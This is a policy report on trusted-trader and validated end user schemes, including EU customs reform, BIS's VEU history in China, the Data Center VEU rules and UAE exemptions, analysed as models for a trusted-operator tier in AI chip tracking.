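The reform keeps AEO status, partly so that smaller companies can still qualify, and adds a more demanding status above it, called Trust and Check. A Trust and Check trader gives customs access to its electronic systems and gets more freedom to move its goods.

| | AEO | Trust and Check trader |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Businesses established in the EU | Importers, exporters and some agents established in the EU, after two years of regular customs operations |
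| What customs can see | Records that allow suitable checks | Three years of past data before approval, then data on goods as close to real time as technically possible |
| In-depth check with a site visit | At least every three years | At least every two years |
| Main benefits | Simplified procedures, lighter security checks, or both | Some goods released without customs stepping in, part of the data supplied later, deferred duties |

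The continuous data covers the movement of goods and their compliance with all applicable rules. Where relevant, the trader must also make available its customs, commercial and transport records, its accounting system, its licenses and the systems that track its goods. The Council's text limits this access to what is proportionate and strictly necessary.

In return, a trader may carry out certain controls itself and release goods at its own premises on behalf of customs. This goes further than giving a data center five days to explain an alert, because customs may never examine the goods. The privilege does not cover goods that need another authority's approval before release.

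The code has stronger safeguards against misplaced trust than CTPAT has shown in practice. A trader must report changes in its ownership, corporate structure, solvency or business model, and customs must reassess its status if the change matters. Customs must suspend a trader's status for fraud. A new EU Customs Authority can also verify a trader's compliance when there are signs of trouble and recommend that the national authority suspend or revoke its status. If the national authority doesn't do enough, the Commission can require the country to act.

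One of these safeguards may be too strict. Customs must also suspend a trader once it learns that the trader has breached another law that customs applies, such as product safety rules, and the provision doesn't require the breach to be serious. A company that imports thousands of products will occasionally get something wrong. If officials applied the rule literally, they would often suspend careful companies, and staff might hesitate to report problems that they are supposed to report under the code. A data center with 100,000 chips would be in much the same position if it lost its status over one mislaid chip.

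Trust and Check is now law but has no track record. EUR-Lex's *Regulation* (2026) lists the reform as Regulation (EU) 2026/2108 of 16 September 2026. It entered into force on 20 September 2026 and will generally apply from 21 September 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU Customs Reform*, although some provisions have their own timetables.

The EU Customs Data Hub, the shared IT system for the data, will take longer. It opens for online sales to consumers in July 2028. For other trade, its use will be voluntary from March 2031 and compulsory from March 2034. Customs may therefore wait years for the full exchange of data, and longer for evidence that it catches more than periodic audits do.

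### How close this comes to fleet telemetry

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already collects similar data on chips. An operator that passed this data to BIS would, like a Trust and Check trader, allow continuous monitoring instead of occasional checks. BIS could see when a chip stopped reporting, rather than finding an empty slot at the next annual inspection.

The customs version covers much more of the business, however. Officials can use a company's accounts, transport records and licenses to compare what its tracking system shows with what it bought, shipped and was allowed to handle. Telemetry from a GPU server can show that the machine is overheating, but it would not normally include the invoice for a replacement board or the contract of the customer using the chip. A closer equivalent would combine telemetry with repair tickets, spare-parts inventories, shipping records and some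 customer information.

Customs also has more independent records to compare with the trader's, since a carrier, a port and a foreign exporter may all hold documents about the same container. A chip that has sat in a rack for two years generates few such records, and the operator holds most of them. Landmark servers and cryptographic attestation can provide some outside confirmation, so they become more important as an agency relies more on the operator's data.

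The exchange behind AEO certification also poses a problem for chip tracking. Customs agencies carry out fewer inspections in return for data, but in chip tracking the data is the source of the alerts. If an operator earned lower priority for its alerts by supplying telemetry, the agency would be obtaining information by agreeing to give it less attention.

It would make more sense to give operators fewer site visits in return for the extra records, or to have software close their alerts when there is a good explanation. Suppose a chip goes silent an hour after a technician opens a repair ticket. The carrier then scans the package, and the manufacturer confirms the serial number on arrival. Software could close that alert without assuming the operator is honest, because two outside companies have confirmed the explanation. Under Trust and Check, by contrast, a trader has to pass the vetting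 as well as share its data.

### Accepting another authority's vetting

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's certification and does not repeat the vetting. Within the EU, every member state must recognize an AEO certified by any other. When a company asks for a simplified procedure, customs must not re-examine criteria that an authority has already checked.

The audit shows how this can import weak vetting. Suppose 26 authorities make a mistake in 1% of their certificates, and the remaining authority makes a mistake in 10%. Recognition gives all certificates the same standing across the EU, although those from the lenient authority are ten times as likely to be wrong. Companies would also have a reason to set up where approval is easiest.

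EU lawmakers addressed this risk for Trust and Check traders. If such a trader moves to another member state, the new authority must reassess it and may suspend its status in the meantime. The Council's text presents the EU-level power to intervene as a way to prevent "backdoor entry" into the EU's customs territory, particularly when one country doubts a trader established in another. The code's article on AEOs has no such mechanism.

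Recognition of foreign schemes is narrower, covering only safety and security benefits. It normally requires the other country to reciprocate, and it depends on an international agreement or an EU legal act. The EU must also accept the foreign scheme's criteria and obligations as equivalent to its own. Negotiators can look at how a scheme works in practice, but comparing only the rules could miss a great deal. CTPAT, for example, required far more investigations of its members than its staff carried out.

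Well-documented cases of one country's weak vetting affecting another through mutual recognition are hard to find. That is only mildly reassuring, because few people seem to have measured the effects. In November 2025, a World Customs Organization (WCO) working group was still discussing how to study the impact of mutual recognition, according to the WCO's *Towards more inclusive trade* (2025).

The strongest practical argument for recognition is that a national authority can inspect sites on its own territory that foreign officers may not be allowed to enter, as CBP found in China. BIS might likewise learn more about a foreign data center from the host government's inspectors than from documents sent to Washington. But a host government that has courted investment in data centers may not want to find missing chips. BIS could use the host government's inspection reports as evidence but still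 set the discount itself, and have its own staff or an independent auditor do random chip counts to test whether the reports are reliable.

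## Validated end users in chipmaking: approval and withdrawal, 2007 to 2025

BIS has already tried vetting foreign companies in a country whose government controlled access to them. In June 2007, it created the validated end user (VEU) program, which let approved companies in China receive exports without a separate license for each shipment. It removed several chip companies from the program in 2024 and 2025, so the program's history covers how the US government both grants and withdraws trusted status.

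### What approval changed

Before the program, an American supplier needed a license to sell most advanced chipmaking equipment to a customer in China. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), an audit of the program's first year, compares the two routes:

| | Individual license | VEU status |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The exporter | The company receiving the goods |
| What it covers | Shipments from one exporter to one recipient | Approved items from any supplier, for use at approved sites |
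| How long it lasts | Usually two years | Until the government revokes it |
| What officials review in advance | Each application | The company, its sites and its list of items |
| What they can check later | The location and use of the licensed goods | The company's records and, if they choose, its sites |

BIS drew up a separate list of items and sites for each company. The list could include equipment, software and technical know-how, but not items controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons. A trusted-operator tier for chips could similarly give lower alert priority to named data centers instead of the whole company. A data center that the operator bought later would then start without the lower priority.

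The Commerce Department expected the program to improve security as well as trade, because staff would handle fewer applications from familiar customers and could look harder at unfamiliar ones. This is also the main argument for giving trusted operators' alerts lower priority. The first five companies had accounted for 18% of the value of licensed trade with China in 2006, and Commerce thought five more could raise the share to 40%.

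Commerce officials were less sure when GAO asked them about this. One said license applications were increasing every year, so any time saved might only let the department maintain its current level of scrutiny. The official who chaired the approval committee could not say whether lesser-known customers would get more checks. An agency that wants a trusted tier to lead to closer scrutiny elsewhere would need to assign the freed staff to that work in advance.

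At first, the program could save little time because companies rarely used it. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment had received any through the program, which handled about 6% of such exports to China. One company was still upgrading its administrative systems, and another blamed a slump in its industry.

### How the committee chose companies

An applicant had to list the items it wanted and the sites that would receive them, agree to visits by US officials, and describe how it would comply with the program's rules. Commerce let each company decide how to show that it would comply. A chipmaker might, for example, have an order-tracing system that visiting officials could use to verify its customer list.

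Commerce reviewed each application in four parts:

- Compliance: the company's ownership, licensing history and plan for following the rules.
- Enforcement: whether the application matched the company's record, and whether officials held any adverse information.
- Items: whether the goods suited the company's stated business.
- Intelligence: what the intelligence agencies knew about everyone involved.

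The application then went to the End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes other agencies. The committee had to agree unanimously to approve a company or add items to its list, but a simple majority could revoke the company's status. A department outvoted on a revocation could escalate the dispute. The same voting rule would be sensible for a chip tier, because agencies may disagree for months about whether an operator's missing chips point to theft or poor records.

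The committee could also ask to visit a company before approving it. It visited none of the first five because its members already knew them from years of license applications. That history was useful evidence, but it came from a system in which officials reviewed exports in advance and often attached conditions. Good conduct under close review is weaker evidence of how a company will behave with less oversight. The same is true of a data center's clean record if investigators were following up on every alert at the time.

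Commerce objected when GAO described the approved companies as "trusted". It preferred "pre-screened", arguing that "trusted" didn't reflect the program's rigorous screening. GAO replied that Commerce officials had used "trusted" themselves, including in testimony to Congress that April. "Pre-screened" was probably more accurate, since Commerce had checked the companies' past but had little experience of how they used goods received under the program.

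### Reviews that depended on China

Approved companies had to certify that they would use the goods only at approved sites and only for civilian purposes. Commerce also sent each company a confidential letter with further conditions, which could include screening its customers or limiting the kinds of chips it made.

Commerce planned three layers of review. In the first, it would check public data, the company's own reports, intelligence and enforcement information every six months. The second, also every six months, would start once the company had received its first shipment and would add export records from the Census Bureau and the suppliers. The third was a possible visit, which the committee could decide on using the results of the other reviews.

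Records might show that a company had bought far more equipment than its business needed, but only a visit could confirm where a machine was and what it was making. Commerce said its long-term support for the program depended on meaningful visits. Yet it approved the first five companies in October 2007 without a specific agreement with Beijing on how to conduct those visits. That same month, China's Ministry of Commerce barred companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. It also asked the United States not to approve any more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms.

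Commerce fell back on a 2004 understanding with China about checks on licensed goods. That understanding required an End-User Statement, a Chinese government document that the VEU rules did not require. In April 2008, Commerce asked the five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily. One company said some of its suppliers kept using their existing licenses to avoid the extra paperwork. Commerce requested one visit under the 2004 understanding, but the two governments agreed to postpone it while they negotiated.

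Commerce was not ready to carry out visits anyway. Ten months after creating the program, it circulated draft procedures for choosing which companies to visit, but the departments still had not agreed on them by September 2008. Commerce had no procedures for conducting the visits, and its export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she did not know how the visits would work.

GAO recommended suspending the program in China until Commerce had an agreement on visits and procedures for conducting them. Commerce replied that the 2004 understanding already covered these visits, that talks on a better arrangement were nearly complete, and that guidance had to be tailored to each company. GAO revised its report to acknowledge the 2004 understanding but kept its recommendation. Commerce had a legal route to a visit, but the only one it had requested had not taken place.

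The VEU program gave up advance review of each shipment in exchange for visits that were not happening, but the licensing system it replaced had also left many goods unchecked. From fiscal 2002 to 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for China, and 903 of them required a check after shipment. GAO found that such checks remained limited, though Commerce would not let it publish the number.

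Chip tracking would make an agency less dependent on site visits, but an investigator may still need to enter a data center when a chip stops reporting. BIS could avoid repeating the mistake of 2007 by granting trusted status only to sites its inspectors have already visited.

### The dispute over two early approvals

The sharpest early criticism of the vetting came from *In China We Trust* (2008), a report by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks the spread of weapons technology. The report argued that two of the first five companies approved should have been rejected because of their owners.

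One was the chipmaker Shanghai Hua Hong NEC (HHNEC). China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that also makes military electronics, indirectly owned a majority of it. In December 2006, the State Department had penalized one of the conglomerate's subsidiaries under a law against weapons proliferation to Iran and Syria. The Justice Department had described another as a "technology procurement arm" of the Chinese military.

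The other was BHA Aerocomposite Parts, an aircraft parts maker partly owned by AVIC I, a state producer of fighters and bombers. Its remaining owners were Boeing and Hexcel, American companies that had both been fined the year before over alleged unlicensed exports to China.

The Wisconsin Project warned that an approved company could order more than it needed and pass the surplus to a military sister company. Pressure transducers, for example, are useful in both chipmaking and uranium enrichment. If the government found out, it might only revoke the company's VEU status, which would not recover the goods.

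The group argued that there was a risk of diversion, but did not show that HHNEC or BHA had diverted anything. One of its examples also counts against ordinary licensing. In the early 1990s, Commerce licensed exports of chipmaking and testing equipment to the subsidiary that the State Department later penalized. After receiving the equipment, the subsidiary sold an air surveillance radar to Iran.

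The military ties prompted a US lawmaker to inquire, according to Export Law Blog (2008). A direct public reply from Commerce to the Wisconsin Project is hard to find, but Commerce's letter to GAO that September addressed ownership. Commerce insisted the screening was rigorous and that none of the five was a "Chinese company". Two were subsidiaries of American companies, two were joint ventures with partial Chinese ownership, and one had shares listed in New York and Hong Kong.

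That answer doesn't address the objection, because a joint venture can have foreign partners and still be partly owned by a military conglomerate. Commerce's review covered ownership, so officials presumably knew about the connections. The disagreement was over how much the conduct of a parent or sister company should count against an applicant whose own business seemed civilian. That conduct should count heavily when the parent can tell the applicant's managers where to send surplus equipment. A data center's owner could likewise tell its managers where to send spare chips.

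Later in 2008, Export Law Blog relayed a Washington Times report that the government might end the program before President Bush left office in January, but the program survived.

### The removals of December 2024

Before 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had removed at least one factory from the program. The factory, Cension, belonged to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese chipmaker that was among the first five companies approved. BIS attributed the removal to "a material change at SMIC" and said neither SMIC nor Cension had done anything prohibited.

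The Bureau of Industry and Security gave less explanation when it removed three more companies in December 2024: the chipmakers CSMC and HHGrace and the equipment maker AMEC. Its notice, *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), gives no reason for the committee's decision, though it mentions that AMEC had also asked to leave.

The removals took effect on 2 December, three days before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Suppliers could still export goods already on their way to a port that day if the export was complete by 2 January. BIS announced no special replacement for VEU status, so the companies' suppliers had to return to the ordinary licensing rules.

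HHGrace appears to be the successor to HHNEC, since it has the name of the Huahong group that controlled HHNEC in 2008. If so, the business kept its status for almost 17 years after the Wisconsin Project objected to it. The 2024 notice doesn't indicate that the committee had come to accept that objection.

The same notice added 140 companies and other organizations to the Entity List, which restricts exports to those that the government considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. None of the three former VEUs was among the additions, which BIS justified on grounds such as aiding military chip production. SMIC, which had passed the original VEU vetting, was already on the list, and BIS tightened the restrictions on it, citing its potential role in making advanced chips. BIS did not accuse SMIC in the notice of misusing its VEU status.

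### The Korean-owned plants in 2025

The United States imposed sweeping controls on chipmaking equipment for China in 2022 but exempted the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) updated the lists of items that the companies' Chinese plants could receive as VEUs. The plants could then import most American goods and technology for chipmaking without individual licenses, despite the 2022 controls.

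The Trump administration announced the end of this arrangement on 29 August 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), called the program a "loophole" and argued that it put American companies at a disadvantage by giving a few foreign companies a privilege that no US-owned chip plant in China had.

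The Bureau of Industry and Security's formal rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), revoked the authorizations of Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries and of Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), without giving a reason or alleging misuse. Intel had already sold the Dalian plant to SK Hynix, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* notes, so all three plants were Korean-owned.

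The companies had 120 days from the rule's publication on 2 September, until 31 December, to obtain licenses. BIS said it intended to grant licenses to keep the existing plants running, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. It expected about 1,000 more license applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 495 hours, or about half an hour per application. This estimate covers filling in the forms, not the time officials would spend reviewing them.

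The US government eventually granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses to bring chipmaking equipment into their Chinese plants in 2026, according to two unnamed people cited in Business Recorder's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025). The report appeared on 30 December, one day before the companies' VEU status ended.

The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* noted that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was losing its VEU status on the same date. TSMC's plant in Nanjing also received an annual license. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) quotes a statement that this license lets suppliers ship controlled items to the plant without licenses of their own. If the Korean licenses work the same way, they preserve much of the convenience of VEU status. The main difference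 is that an annual license ends unless the government renews it, whereas VEU status lasted until the government revoked it.

### Misuse or a change of policy

The 2025 withdrawals were a change of policy. BIS gave competition as its reason and promised that supplies to the same plants would continue, which it is unlikely to have done if it suspected them of diverting equipment. The reason for the 2024 removals is less certain. They were part of a wider tightening of chip controls, which suggests a policy motive, but BIS may have had unpublished concerns about the companies. Outsiders cannot rule this out because Commerce has kept its conditions for VEUs and the number of its checks in China confidential.

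The government has not publicly attributed any of these withdrawals to a finding of misuse, so they are weak evidence of how often vetted companies break the rules or how quickly the government would notice. A long period without withdrawals would be equally weak evidence if visits were rare. To learn from demotions in a chip tier, BIS would have to record whether each one followed missing chips, a change of ownership or a new policy, even if it kept the details secret.

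Removing a company for policy reasons can still be legitimate, since the government may decide that a privilege no longer serves its purpose. But it weakens the incentive to behave well, because an operator that expects to lose its status at the next change of administration has less reason to spend money on keeping it.

### Withdrawing status from a large operator

The government removed three Chinese companies in 2024 with almost no notice, but it gave the Korean-owned plants four months' notice and a substitute before their status ended. It chose not to cut the plants off, though it may have been able to. The change still restricted them, because BIS had ruled out licenses for expansion and upgrades, and each plant's access now depended on a yearly decision.

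Demoting a data center in a chip tier should be easier in one respect, because the chips already installed would keep running and the operator's customers would not lose service. But the agency would suddenly need more investigators. If the 100,000-chip fleet in the earlier example belonged to a trusted operator and the agency checked only a tenth of its alerts, the agency would need the equivalent of two and a half investigators for that fleet. Demoting the operator would raise that to 25.

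An agency that had counted on the reduced workload might not have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts, and would be tempted to leave the operator's status alone. It could keep some investigators in reserve, or demote the operator one site at a time, starting where the chips went missing. It could also copy the annual licenses and let the lower alert priority lapse each year unless officials renew it. But an expiry date helps only if the agency can handle the extra alerts that follow. Otherwise, officials will renew the lower priority to avoid them.

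## The Data Center VEU program: what vetting was to require

In October 2024, BIS extended validated end user (VEU) status from factories to data centers. The status would still replace many individual export licenses with one general authorization, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In return, BIS asked data centers for far more information than it had asked of chipmakers in 2007, including who their customers were and, twice a year, what chips they held.

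These requirements are an obvious starting point for a trusted-operator tier because they describe in detail how a data center could earn the government's trust. But BIS removed the program in November 2026, and no public record shows that the agency ever approved a data center under it.

### Who could apply and what they had to disclose

The full rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024), took effect on 2 October 2024. It covered data centers in any country to which advanced chip exports needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Either the data center or a supplier acting on its behalf could apply. A rejected applicant could still seek ordinary licenses, so a company risked little by applying. BIS expected ten applications.

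Each applicant had to describe:

- Ownership: its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business with governments, armed forces or organizations on the Entity List.
- Customers: all current and potential ones, unless the law or other exceptional circumstances prevented the applicant from naming them.
- Physical security: the protection at each site, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and the rules on which employees could enter.
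- Information security: plans for logging activity, handling incidents and managing tenants' accounts, with an estimate of how much computing power each use required.
- Supply chain: a plan to keep out Chinese equipment and vendors.
- Compliance: staff training on export controls, and a record-keeping system that met BIS's rules.

The End-User Review Committee, the interagency group that also vetted the chipmakers, would weigh these answers alongside the applicant's export record and the host country's export controls. It could visit the site before deciding but did not have to.

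In addition to the application, the committee would consider whether the host government had given the United States assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. The host government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments to give these assurances. This was an improvement on 2007, when Commerce had not settled inspections with Beijing in advance.

However, the rule did not explicitly require the assurances to include access for US inspectors. In its application, the company agreed to inspections, but that agreement would be of little use if its government later forbade the visit.

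### Duties after approval

BIS would send each approved company a letter with conditions suited to the risks. A letter might require the company to bar anyone working for an Entity List organization or to limit the computing power it provides to customers from countries of concern.

Every approved data center would also report to BIS by 15 July and 15 January each year. The reports would cover the data center's inventory of items received under the program, when each item arrived and who took delivery, how it was using its computing power, and what each customer was doing with its share. BIS would periodically review the company's records and could do so on site, but the rule set no minimum number of visits.

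The data center could use the chips only at its own facility in an authorized location. It could move them to another of its authorized sites in the same country, but it needed separate permission to send them abroad or hand them to another company. These limits would help an investigator, because a chip found anywhere else without that permission would violate them, however well the committee had vetted its owner.

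BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an approval "entirely or in part", so it could presumably have demoted one building and left the rest of the company alone. The rule listed no specific grounds for these actions, but it treated the application as a continuing statement of fact and required the company to report any material change promptly. If a company hid a new owner, BIS could act on that without proving that any chips were missing.

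### Universal and national status

BIS rewrote the program three and a half months later as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's attempt to manage the spread of advanced chips worldwide. Under the new rule, advanced chips needed a license almost everywhere, and most countries faced limits on how many they could import. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, sets out two kinds of Data Center VEU:

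| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company could be based | The United States or 18 listed partners, such as Japan and Germany | Anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries |
| Where it could put chips | Many countries under one approval | One country per approval |
| Limit on chips | Percentages of the company's worldwide computing power | A fixed ceiling in each country, rising until 2027 |
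| Conditions for approval | Only the published guidelines | The guidelines, plus others depending on the country |
| Customer list | Not required | Required in the application and in reports |
| Control on moving chips abroad | 60 days' notice to BIS | Separate permission, and an account of how the company could verify that chips had not left the country |

For that last item, the rule's example was measuring ping times to nearby secure servers, which is the landmark method of chip tracking. BIS asked only national applicants about it and set no standard for how often they should check or how accurate the result should be.

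Universal VEUs did not have to explain how they would verify their chips' locations. In this respect the program already had a trusted tier, which companies qualified for largely by having their headquarters in an eligible country. Both kinds of VEU had to meet the same security guidelines, so the exemption did not reflect better security.

The new rule also required vetting for both companies when one owned the chips and the other operated them. A chip tier would benefit from the same requirement, because an investigator may need the owner's purchase records as well as the operator's repair tickets.

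BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required data centers to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard security levels for cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Unlike CBP's trial of private validators, this outside check would have been compulsory.

Some of the other standards were specific. Server areas could have no windows, and each site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company had to install mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering with chips. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, and it needed a program to detect threats from its own staff.

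The guidelines also required the company to keep a chain of custody for chips during shipping, take an inventory on arrival, and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. The company had to dispose of chips in a way that others could verify.

BIS was stricter about ownership than it had been with chipmakers in 2007. A data center, its parent companies and its subsidiaries could have no ties to military end users in countries such as China, and joint research counted as a tie. The company also had to report almost any stake or debt held by a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. These guidelines would probably have ruled out HHNEC, the chipmaker whose military ties the Wisconsin Project had criticized.

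### A worked example of the limits

A universal VEU could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS measured a company's computing power by adding up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips it owned. US export rules use TPP as a measure for individual chips.

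Suppose an American universal VEU owned a million Nvidia H100 chips. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put the other 500,000 in partner countries, or put up to 250,000 of them in non-partner countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one, such as Malaysia. To use the full 250,000, it would need sites in at least four non-partner countries, because three could hold only 210,000. To put 100,000 chips in Malaysia, it would need about 1.43 million worldwide.

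National VEUs instead had fixed ceilings, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP per chip. At that rate, a national VEU could have had about 40,000 H100s in one country in early 2025 and about 317,000 by 2027. The 2027 limit is more than four times what the universal VEU in the example could put in Malaysia.

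Companies without VEU status were allowed far fewer chips. Apart from small orders, buyers in most countries shared a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,000 H100s. BIS could double this if the host government gave assurances. Even with a doubled allocation, a single national VEU could have had more than three times as many chips as all the buyers sharing it.

A status worth that much gives an operator strong reasons both to look after its chips and to avoid telling BIS when some go missing.

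The limits reduce how many chips a company can lose in one country, but they don't help find missing ones. If 70 of the 70,000 chips in Malaysia disappeared, the company's share there would fall from 7% to about 6.99%, which is still within the rules.

Chips that a company lost, damaged or resold no longer counted toward its national ceiling. This let an honest operator replace failed chips, but an operator at its ceiling could also sell 1,000 chips to a smuggler, record them as failures and order 1,000 more. BIS would have had to check such write-offs at least as carefully as it checked alerts.

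### Removal without a known approval

Most of these requirements never came into use. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the rule's general compliance date and 15 January 2026 as the effective date of the baseline security standards for VEUs.

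The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. It is unclear how BIS would have treated an application during that time, because the data center program predated the Diffusion Rule, which then rewrote it. A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed Data Center VEU status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS now relies on other controls, with exemptions for some companies.

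BIS lists approved VEUs in a supplement to its regulations. The edition of 17 May 2026, in BIS's *Part 748*, lists five: the Chinese operations of AMD, Applied Materials, Boeing and Lam Research, and General Electric's operations in India. All five held the older, general kind of status. BIS had amended the list twice since October 2024, both times to remove chip companies.

This is strong evidence, but not proof, that BIS had approved no data center by then. The Diffusion Rule let a company use its approval letter before BIS updated the list, so BIS could have approved a data center that wasn't yet listed. BIS could also have approved one between May and November 2026. Neither seems likely, because BIS had stopped supporting the program.

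Nobody can therefore check whether vetted data centers lost fewer chips than others, or whether BIS would have carried out the inspections it reserved the right to make. The Data Center VEU requirements can be judged only as written, whereas CTPAT has an incident log that, despite serious gaps, records what happened after CBP vetted companies.

### What the requirements would tell an investigator

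Suppose a chip at an approved data center goes silent. To give that alert a lower priority because of the operator's status, an investigator needs some reason to think the chip is still there. The program's requirements vary a great deal in how much they help:

| Requirement | Are the chips still there? | Is the site secure? | What are tenants doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership checks | No evidence | Managers have less reason to divert chips | No evidence |
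| Security plans in the application | No evidence | On paper, at approval | How they log in, but not what they run |
| Yearly outside attestation (2025) | No count required | Yes, once a year | No evidence |
| Twice-yearly inventory | Yes, by the operator's own count | No evidence | No evidence |
| On-site review | Yes, if inspectors count chips | Yes, on the day | Whatever the records contain |
| Ping times (national VEUs, 2025) | Only that they are in the country | No evidence | No evidence |
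| Customer list | No evidence | No evidence | Who rents, but not for what |
| Report on computing use (2024) | A weak sign that they are running | No evidence | In outline, by the operator's account |

The inventory is the most relevant of the regular reports, but it is slow. If a chip left the building on 1 July, the first report that should show it missing would be due on 15 January, 198 days later, whereas a tracker could raise an alert within hours.

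The inventory would also be hard to match to a particular alert, because neither version of the rule specifically required serial numbers. The 2025 guidelines called for quantities and types, so an operator could report the right number of H100s even if it had replaced a smuggled one with another from elsewhere. The 2024 rule's phrase "current inventory of eligible items received" might even have let an operator work from its delivery records without checking the racks.

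Under the 2024 rule, BIS could have used its approval letters to require serial numbers. The 2025 rule removed that option for universal VEUs by barring BIS from making approval depend on anything beyond the published guidelines. BIS could still audit these VEUs' records and buildings, which would have allowed random chip counts.

The 2025 guidelines newly required each company to report how many chips it had lost, scrapped, moved or sold. This figure would be very useful alongside a tracker. Suppose a tracker showed that 520 chips had permanently stopped responding over six months, while the operator reported that 500 had left service. Before opening any alerts, the investigator would know that at least 20 chips needed an explanation. With serial numbers, the investigator could also identify them. The operator could still have lied about the other 500, so it would be worth checking a sample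 of its disposal records.

Checking ping times is faster than taking inventory, but a check that only confirms which country a chip is in would miss one moved from an approved data center to a warehouse across town. Near a border, the check might not reliably identify the country.

The security standards support giving alerts lower priority, though more indirectly. Guards, staff vetting and a chain of custody make theft harder, so when a chip at a well-protected site stops reporting, it is more likely to be broken than it would be elsewhere. This is reasonable, and the yearly attestation would have kept the evidence fairly current, whereas a security plan from 2025 proves little about a building in 2028. But guards work for the operator, and if its managers decided to sell chips, the guards might well let them leave. The ownership checks address that risk only by screening out some companies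 with an obvious motive.

None of the location evidence would reveal misuse by a tenant. Renting a chip to a prohibited company over the internet is also diversion, and it can happen while the chip sits in its approved rack, answers every ping and appears in every inventory.

The 2024 rule required the most information about customers, with both a list of them and a description of what they were doing. The Diffusion Rule dropped the description for everyone and the customer list for universal VEUs. Instead, it banned certain uses, including work for Chinese military and intelligence bodies, and required companies to log usage and keep compliance records for five years. BIS could ask for those records, but it would first need a reason to look. A customer list may not show who is using the chips either, since the company that signs the contract may be renting on behalf of someone else.

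A tier based on these requirements would therefore have to treat alerts differently depending on their subject. Good security and a reliable count could justify waiting longer to investigate a silent chip, but not to investigate an alert about who is using a chip.

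## Exemptions for named companies and US-headquartered operators

A company would have had to describe its owners, customers and security in detail to gain lighter licensing under the Data Center VEU program. Two BIS rules from 2026 require much less of some companies. One exempts a list of approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the other exempts American companies in five countries where chips tend to go missing. Bills in Congress would make exemptions depend on American nationality, audits and security conditions. These exemptions concern permission to receive chips, not the priority of tracking alerts, but they suggest which companies a trusted-operator tier would admit first.

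### The approved list for the UAE

Advanced chips sent to the UAE generally need a license. On 14 July 2026, BIS published a rule that lifts this requirement for recipients on an approved list, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026). The list has three groups:

- Eight US companies and their subsidiaries, including those based in the UAE: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.
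- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors.
- The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its cloud business Core42, for 270 days.

If the 270 days run from publication, they end on 10 April 2027. To stay on the list after that, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a company's question about the rules.

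Other businesses in the UAE can use the same procedure to join. BIS judges each applicant case by case on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with export rules and its compliance record. BIS consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and has 30 days to review the request. That may be enough time to search license files and intelligence reports, but it leaves little time to visit a data center and count chips. CBP allows 90 days just to check a CTPAT applicant's paperwork.

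BIS also trusts some companies more than others. G42 and Core42 can receive chips without a license, but unlike the eight US companies and the government agencies, they cannot use a broader license exception for other sensitive goods. The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX is not on the list, though BIS will look favorably on license applications that involve it. A chip tier could likewise lower the priority of a new member's alerts slightly at first, then further as evidence accumulated.

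The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Buyers and intermediaries do not have to be listed, so a chip could pass through an unlisted dealer on its way to Microsoft. If the chip disappeared in transit, investigators could not use Microsoft's status to judge the dealer. An alert about a chip in transit should therefore keep its full priority until the trusted operator confirms delivery.

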